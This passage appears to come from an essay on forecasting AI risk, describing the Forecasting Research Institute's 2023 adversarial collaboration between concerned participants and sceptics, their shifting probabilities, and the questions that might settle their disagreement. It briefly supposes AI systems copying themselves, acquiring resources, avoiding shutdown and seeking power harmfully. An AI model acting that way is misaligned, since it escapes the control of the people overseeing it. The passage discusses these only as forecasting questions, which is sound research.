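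FRI's eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 was a better test of whether more discussion would help. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

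The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from results about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research that reassures or alarms one side may therefore have little effect on the other. For example, a new alignment method might matter a great deal to someone who thinks dangerous AI is likely, but not to someone who hasn't yet seen an AI system that needs it.

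One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger in Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. By the same arithmetic as in Carlsmith's case, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09% if there is no such finding, so they could go years without one and hardly change their minds.

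Even one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. FRI found that much of the groups' disagreement was about longer-term matters, including how well society would respond to dangers from AI. Karger suggests that some people have more faith than others in regulators, whatever the threat. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which fits his suggestion.

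But the sceptics' low numbers may not mean that they trust society to control AI. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human wellbeing, they gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. A sceptic who expects four more centuries of human control can give a very low probability of disempowerment by 2070 without much confidence in governments.
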